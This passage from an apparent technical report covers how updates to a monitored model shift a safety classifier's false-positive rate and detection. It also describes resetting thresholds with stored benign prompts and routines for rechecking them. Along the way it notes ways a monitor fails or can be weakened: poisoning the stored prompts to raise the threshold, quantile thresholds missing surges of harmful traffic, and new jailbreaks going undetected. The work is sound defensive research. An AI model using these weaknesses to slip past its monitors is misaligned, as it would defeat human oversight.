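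If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but more safe prompts cross the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation doubles a 1% false-positive rate, and a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases it to 15%. The updates also changed the spread of the scores. Using only the mean and spread of the benign scores, Shire and Kim could account for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons.

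It is less clear which updates are dangerous. Eight of the ten increases came from a first group of nine cases, which were chosen without a preset rule and mostly involved turning base models into instruct models. In a second group of nine, chosen by a preset rule, only three cases moved by a factor of two or more. The groups also differed in prompt format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the type of update. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

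### Resetting the threshold

To repair the threshold after an update, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and set a new threshold on the resulting scores. In the nine cases of the first group, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The repair needed no new labels, but it did need the stored prompts, because scores from before the update can't be used to set the new threshold. The stored prompts must also be trustworthy, since anyone who can add harmful prompts to them can push the threshold up.

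Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old sensitivity. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, detection fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset, and from 71% to 63% on the second dataset. For the other updates tested, detection after the reset was close to its earlier level or higher.

An operator without stored prompts could set the threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as before the update. This worked while harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant, and the detection rate fell to between 20% and 32%. A review quota has the same weakness.

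When the monitored model is updated, the operator of a classifier that reads only text should run the stored prompts through the new model and score its responses. Rescoring the old model's stored responses would show no problem, because the update doesn't change the score of a given text. But the new model may write differently, with longer answers or more warnings, and the classifier may score those answers higher.

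### A routine for rechecking

The operator should store the safe prompts, or the complete conversations if the classifier reads them, along with their sources, dates and groups of related items. The operator should also record the exact version of the classifier, its prompt, the policy, the threshold and the rule used to set it. Some of the safe items should be reserved for testing and never used to set thresholds. If the true false positive rate is still 1%, the classifier will flag 17 or more of 1,000 reserved items in about 3% of checks. If the rate has doubled, it will flag that many in about 78% of checks. A test on 5,000 items would detect nearly every doubling.

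The operator should repeat this check before deploying any change to the monitored model, the classifier, its prompt or the policy, and when the system begins serving a new language or group of users. Between changes, the operator can watch the daily number of flags for early signs of a problem. The example classifier raises about 10,890 flags a day, and chance alone would rarely move this by more than 200 or 300. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the classifier would raise about 1,000 more.

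Adjusting the cut-off automatically does not replace these checks. Kotte tested a method that moves the cut-off after each answer according to whether the answer was right. It reduced the share of missed targets from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it failed in the same 14 of 16 abrupt moves to new datasets. It also needs quick feedback on individual decisions, which a safety team rarely has.

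The operator can refresh the safe items with little labelling. A random sample of 1,000 responses from the example traffic contains about one unsafe response, and only the highest-scoring items affect the threshold. Experts can read the top 50 or so, remove any that are unsafe, and treat everything else in the sample as safe. They can't skip this step for a strict target such as 0.1%, which allows only one item in 1,000, because a single unsafe response would use up that allowance.

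Sensitivity is much harder to monitor. A fall from 90% to 50% would remove only 400 flags a day, less than 4% of the total, and ordinary changes in traffic could hide that. Unsafe responses are also so rare that collecting them takes a lot of work. Experts have to find and label them using audits of unflagged traffic, user reports and deliberate attacks on the system.

Rerunning old unsafe items after an update is still worthwhile, and would have revealed the fall in detection from 74% to 37% in the second Mistral case. But old items can't show how the classifier handles a new jailbreak, and developers may since have trained on them. The operator therefore needs a fair number of newly labelled unsafe items at every recheck. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 responses produced by a new attack, its sensitivity to that attack could be anywhere from 82% to 95%.
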